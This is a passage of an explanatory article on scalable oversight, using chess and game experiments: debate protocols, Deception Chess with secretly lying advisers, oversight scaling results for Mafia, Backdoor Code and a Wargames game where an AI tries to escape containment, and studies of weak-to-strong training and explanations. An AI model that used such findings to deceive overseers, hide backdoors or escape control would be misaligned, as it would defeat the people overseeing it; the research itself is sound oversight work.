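The claim "No enemy reply defeats this plan" is a worst case for these protocols. If the enemy has 1,000 possible replies, the claim has 1,000 parts, and a single false part makes the whole claim false, so ρ is 1,000. Bob could reject the argument as too sensitive even if the plan were sound.

Claims about averages are often less sensitive to a single false part. Suppose Alice says that a plan works for 80 of 100 possible positions of the enemy's reserves, and the judge wants to know whether it works for more than half. At least 30 of the 80 would have to be false to change the answer, so checking one of the 80 at random would expose a lie that large at least 37.5% of the time. But an average can also depend on a single part. If any one of 1,000 situations could contain a hidden loss of 2,000 points, as in the earlier example of a rare disaster,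 the claim that a strategy gains on average is as sensitive as the claim about every reply.

A debate over whole strategies avoids the 1,000-part claim by making the second adviser choose the reply, so the judge has to assess only an average. But the second adviser may then face the difficulty Bob had with the factors. Before 2022, a critic of KataGo could have been sure the program had some weakness, since nobody thinks it plays perfectly, but unable to name one. That critic would have lost a debate over whole strategies. Under the prover–estimator rules, the critic could have won by spreading doubt over many parts, but the same tactic would work against every other strong but imperfect program. That verdict would be of little use to an overseer who only needs a program that beats human players.

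Both protocols also assume that each part has a right answer independent of the others. With hidden information, "bluffing with this hand is correct" has no right answer without knowing how often the actor bluffs, so the advisers have to split the claim by ranges rather than by single hands. In the bluffing game, the claim that the equilibrium strategy earns 0.75 splits into the value of the actor's range after a bet and its value after a check. If either figure is false, a judge who checks one at random will catch a false one at least half the time. In full-scale poker, a human judge would need a solver to check even one such figure.

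## How well weaker overseers have judged stronger players

The theorems about debate assume advisers who argue almost perfectly. In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong tried a rougher version with people playing chess. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weak player gets advice from three stronger ones. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two secretly want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. The opponent is a chess program that should beat the player but lose to the advisers, so the result depends largely on whose advice the player follows. The game models people asking AI systems for help with a problem they can't solve themselves, when some of those systems may be deceiving them.

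### Two games of Deception Chess

In the first game, the player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, the advisers about 1500 to 1600, and the program about 1200 to 1300. The four people discussed the moves in a group chat for two and a half hours. Alex won, but had not worked out whom to trust, and at the end gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was honest.

The liars mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain Alex's trust. Zane, the honest adviser, also made mistakes. Zane once recommended a poor queen move. A liar warned that this was probably a plot, and Alex found the best move by listening to the liar. Later Alex rejected a sacrifice that Zane thought would win easily, because it looked suspicious.

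In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on a popular chess website. Max lost, whereas Alex had won while trusting a liar. Max said afterwards that one of the liars had been obvious. But when time was running out, Max followed that liar's suggestion to capture a rook, which the honest adviser called a horrible blunder, and lost the queen in return.

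Zane organized only these two games, and one win in two is consistent with any true success rate from about 1% to 99%.

People on the forum disagreed about what the games showed. Zane found Alex's win mildly encouraging but worried after the second game that a wider skill gap favors the liars. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as an honest adviser. One commenter concluded from this that debate is not a good safety technique.

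Zane also partly attributed Max's loss to the time limit and Max's confusion about chess notation. A commenter objected that the experiment should measure the effects of both, since people who rely on AI advice will also be hurried and confused. Another commenter replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. A game with only honest advisers would have helped settle the disagreement.

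Another criticism was that the player could identify the liars from how their earlier suggestions had turned out. The commenter proposed testing single moves instead, chosen so that strong players agree on the answer and weak players can't see it.

A commenter on the original proposal asked why Zane had picked a game in which nothing is hidden. The commenter suspected that liars would fool the player more easily in poker or backgammon, and that these games better model the real world. In chess, Max could in principle have seen that the queen was under attack. In poker, a liar can defend a bad call by pointing to hands the opponent might hold, and often nobody learns what the opponent had.

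The reply was that luck makes such an experiment much harder to run, because the advisers have to beat the opponent reliably and the opponent has to beat the player. According to figures one commenter cited, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins 72.9% of games in chess but only 53.6% in backgammon. It would take about 19 games of chess, or about 770 of backgammon, for that player's edge to be two standard errors from zero.

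### Overseers 400 points weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used language models on both sides, which let them play far more games. Each game has an overseer and a model that tries to defeat the oversight. They rated both with the Elo formula from chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

*G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is the other model's. An overseer with an equal rating has a 50% chance, and one rated 400 points lower has a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%. Based on the rough ratings above, Alex would also have beaten the program about 9% of the time without advice.

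Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's rating at a particular game from its general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. They propose that skill at a game rises linearly with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, the model isn't capable enough to play at all. On the upper one, it already plays perfectly, so more intelligence doesn't help, as in tic-tac-toe.

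Researchers tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. They had language models write programs for the game and found roughly the expected pattern, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

They then studied four oversight games. The table shows the overseers' success rates when the model they oversee is 400 points ahead in general ability:

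| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Audit a program for hidden functions | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI contained | 9.4% |

Wargames is a role-play about an AI company in which another language model narrates events and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. When Epstein reran AI judges with that much freedom, they changed about one ruling in seven, so some of the Wargames results may depend on the judge. Engels and colleagues also point out that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

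The rates in the table are projections from fitted curves, and they assume *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

More steps don't always help. Suppose a game favors overseers so much that one who is 400 points behind in general ability still succeeds half the time in a single step. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the overall chance to 58%, because each step succeeds 76% of the time and both must succeed. With three steps, the chance falls to 56%. If the game favors neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

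Debate produced the most encouraging result. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, judging skill improved with general ability but debating skill did not, so stronger debaters did not cancel out the judges' gains. On another set, neither skill changed much with general ability. All these questions have known answers, unlike the question of whether a bluff was wise.

Overseers had low success rates in Mafia, where roles are secret, and in Wargames, where moves are secret. This fits the forum commenter's suspicion about hidden information. But overseers did just as badly in Backdoor Code, where they could read the whole program, and the games differ in many other ways.

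### Learning from a weaker teacher

Overseers also use their judgments to train the models they oversee. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested how much a strong model could learn from a weak model's flawed answers. For the chess part, they trained a small model on puzzles with the correct first moves. The small model then answered new puzzles, and they trained a larger model on those answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers.

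They measured the share of the gap between the two models that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

Suppose the teacher solves 20% of puzzles and the larger model solves 60% after training on correct answers. If the larger model solves 36% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 16 points of the 40-point gap, or 40%.

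In chess, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was only a little smaller than the student. With the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share in chess but a larger share in language tasks, often more than half. Having the teacher train the student through two models of intermediate size improved the chess results, especially for the largest students.

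An overseer of a superhuman player could not calculate this share, because doing so requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also found that in other tasks, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up the teacher's errors. The researchers could stop training at the best moment only by checking against the correct answers.

These models are now long out of date, and a recent chess model has far surpassed the model it first learned from. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built Queen, a small language model connected to a strong chess network. Queen learned to explain moves from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a chess rating of 2071. After this training, Queen's rating was 1782. Seven rounds of training on its own analysis then raised it to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical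 grandmaster.

But in every round, Stockfish removed explanations that rested on bad moves. Queen's success therefore shows that a student can overtake its teacher when a reliable checker is available, a different situation from the one Burns and colleagues studied. No comparable checker exists for price negotiations or river crossings.

### Raising the overseer's skill

Another approach is to make the overseer better at the game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, to teach four current or former world champions.

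The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They discarded the 97.6% they could not use to teach a weaker version of the program, then removed about a quarter of the rest because patterns from human games explained them just as well. Each remaining pattern, or *concept*, came with chess positions in which AlphaZero's plan depended on it.

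The grandmasters first solved puzzles made from these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. This table shows how many of their moves matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
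| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out.

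Most overseers are not grandmasters and may need the plan explained in words. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had a language model turn an engine's analysis into a short written plan that covered several possible replies. They then gave 30 university students puzzles, some with no help, some with the explanation from a chess manual, and some with the model's plan.

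The researchers scored each student by the chance of winning from the final position, according to Stockfish. In one version of the test, the opponent always made the engine's preferred reply. In the other, the researchers tried three good replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled worst:

| Help | Preferred reply only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 43.7% |
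| Chess manual | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Model's plan | 60.4% | 51.3% |
| Perfect play, for comparison | 72.2% | 72.2% |

Both kinds of help improved the students' play. But when the opponent could choose among three replies, the benefit of the model's plan fell from 15 points to under 8, while the manual's fell from 12 to 9. A test that followed only the expected line would have ranked the model's plan first, though the difference between the two is small in both conditions.

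Describing moves helped much more than naming general ideas. In a separate test on 100 puzzles, the language model o3 scored 62.2% without help, 61.1% with a list of relevant concepts such as "fork" or "king safety", and 85.1% with the engine's analysis of the main replies. This matches what happened to Max, whose advisers could offer little beyond general principles.

### Better judgment or only more confidence

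*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests whether explanations help distinguish good moves from bad ones, since an explanation can sound convincing without doing so. Press and Golubev showed language models positions reached by Stockfish's preferred move and by a weaker one, and asked what made the difference. The models had to write each answer as a small program that checks whether a feature is present on the board.

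The researchers then ran these programs on 24 new positions. Eight followed the better move and kept its advantage, and eight followed the weaker move. The other eight followed the better move but included a later mistake that lost the advantage. An explanation's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

Most explanations failed. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%, and the best of the eight models reached only 17.3%. Claude Opus 5 gave one explanation that amounted to "both sides still have a queen and at least one rook." That was true of the examples the model had seen, but also of every position in which the advantage had disappeared.

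Press and Golubev then had the models build a stock of general ideas, keeping only those that appeared more often in winning positions than in losing ones across 200,000 examples. Explanations drawn from this stock scored much higher, up to 29.6% for Fable 5. Higher-scoring sets of ideas were also better at identifying the move Stockfish rated best.

Fifteen titled players made 232 choices between an explanation from the new method and one the same model wrote without it. They preferred the higher-scoring explanation 60.8% of the time, and the margin of error just includes 50%. Two players judging the same pair agreed 63% of the time. On the questions where everyone agreed, they preferred the higher-scoring explanation 77.5% of the time. If titled players often like an explanation that fails on new positions, weaker players can hardly rely on their own judgment of one.

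Fluency is an even worse guide. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate explanations from several chess-playing models from 1 to 5. One small model, C1-4B, lost all 32 test games but scored 4.94 for fluency, while Queen, by far the strongest player, scored 4.45. Queen also scored only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose chess rating is more than 600 points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol was grading its own explanations, so its lead may be inflated, but an overseer who chose an adviser by these scores would have chosen a much weaker player.

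Checking the argument step by step can also mislead. In ordinary positions, Queen's recommended move was sound 97.1% of the time, but the full line of play it gave in support was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time. An overseer who rejected every move supported by a flawed line would therefore have rejected a sound move in at least 30% of cases.

Players can also understand an idea without acting on it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, reported that after the lesson, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. One grandmaster matched AlphaZero on a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move on a puzzle about the same concept afterwards. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but this praise would not have shown which of them had learned the ideas.

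The students' results are the best evidence that explanations can improve play and not only confidence, because the students had to find good moves against replies they had not chosen. But all their plans came from an honest engine. The titled players knew which side was better and had to judge only the reasons. Neither study tested whether an explanation helps a reader reject a bad move, which is what Alex and Max had to do.

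To test how persuasion affects weak players' judgment, researchers could give them persuasive arguments for both good and bad moves, then record how often they were right and how sure they felt. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a related experiment, a game in which language models advise other language models. It measures how persuasive the adviser is and how vigilant the advised player is, separately from how well either performs the task. The same measures could be applied to people, whose vigilance may be quite different.
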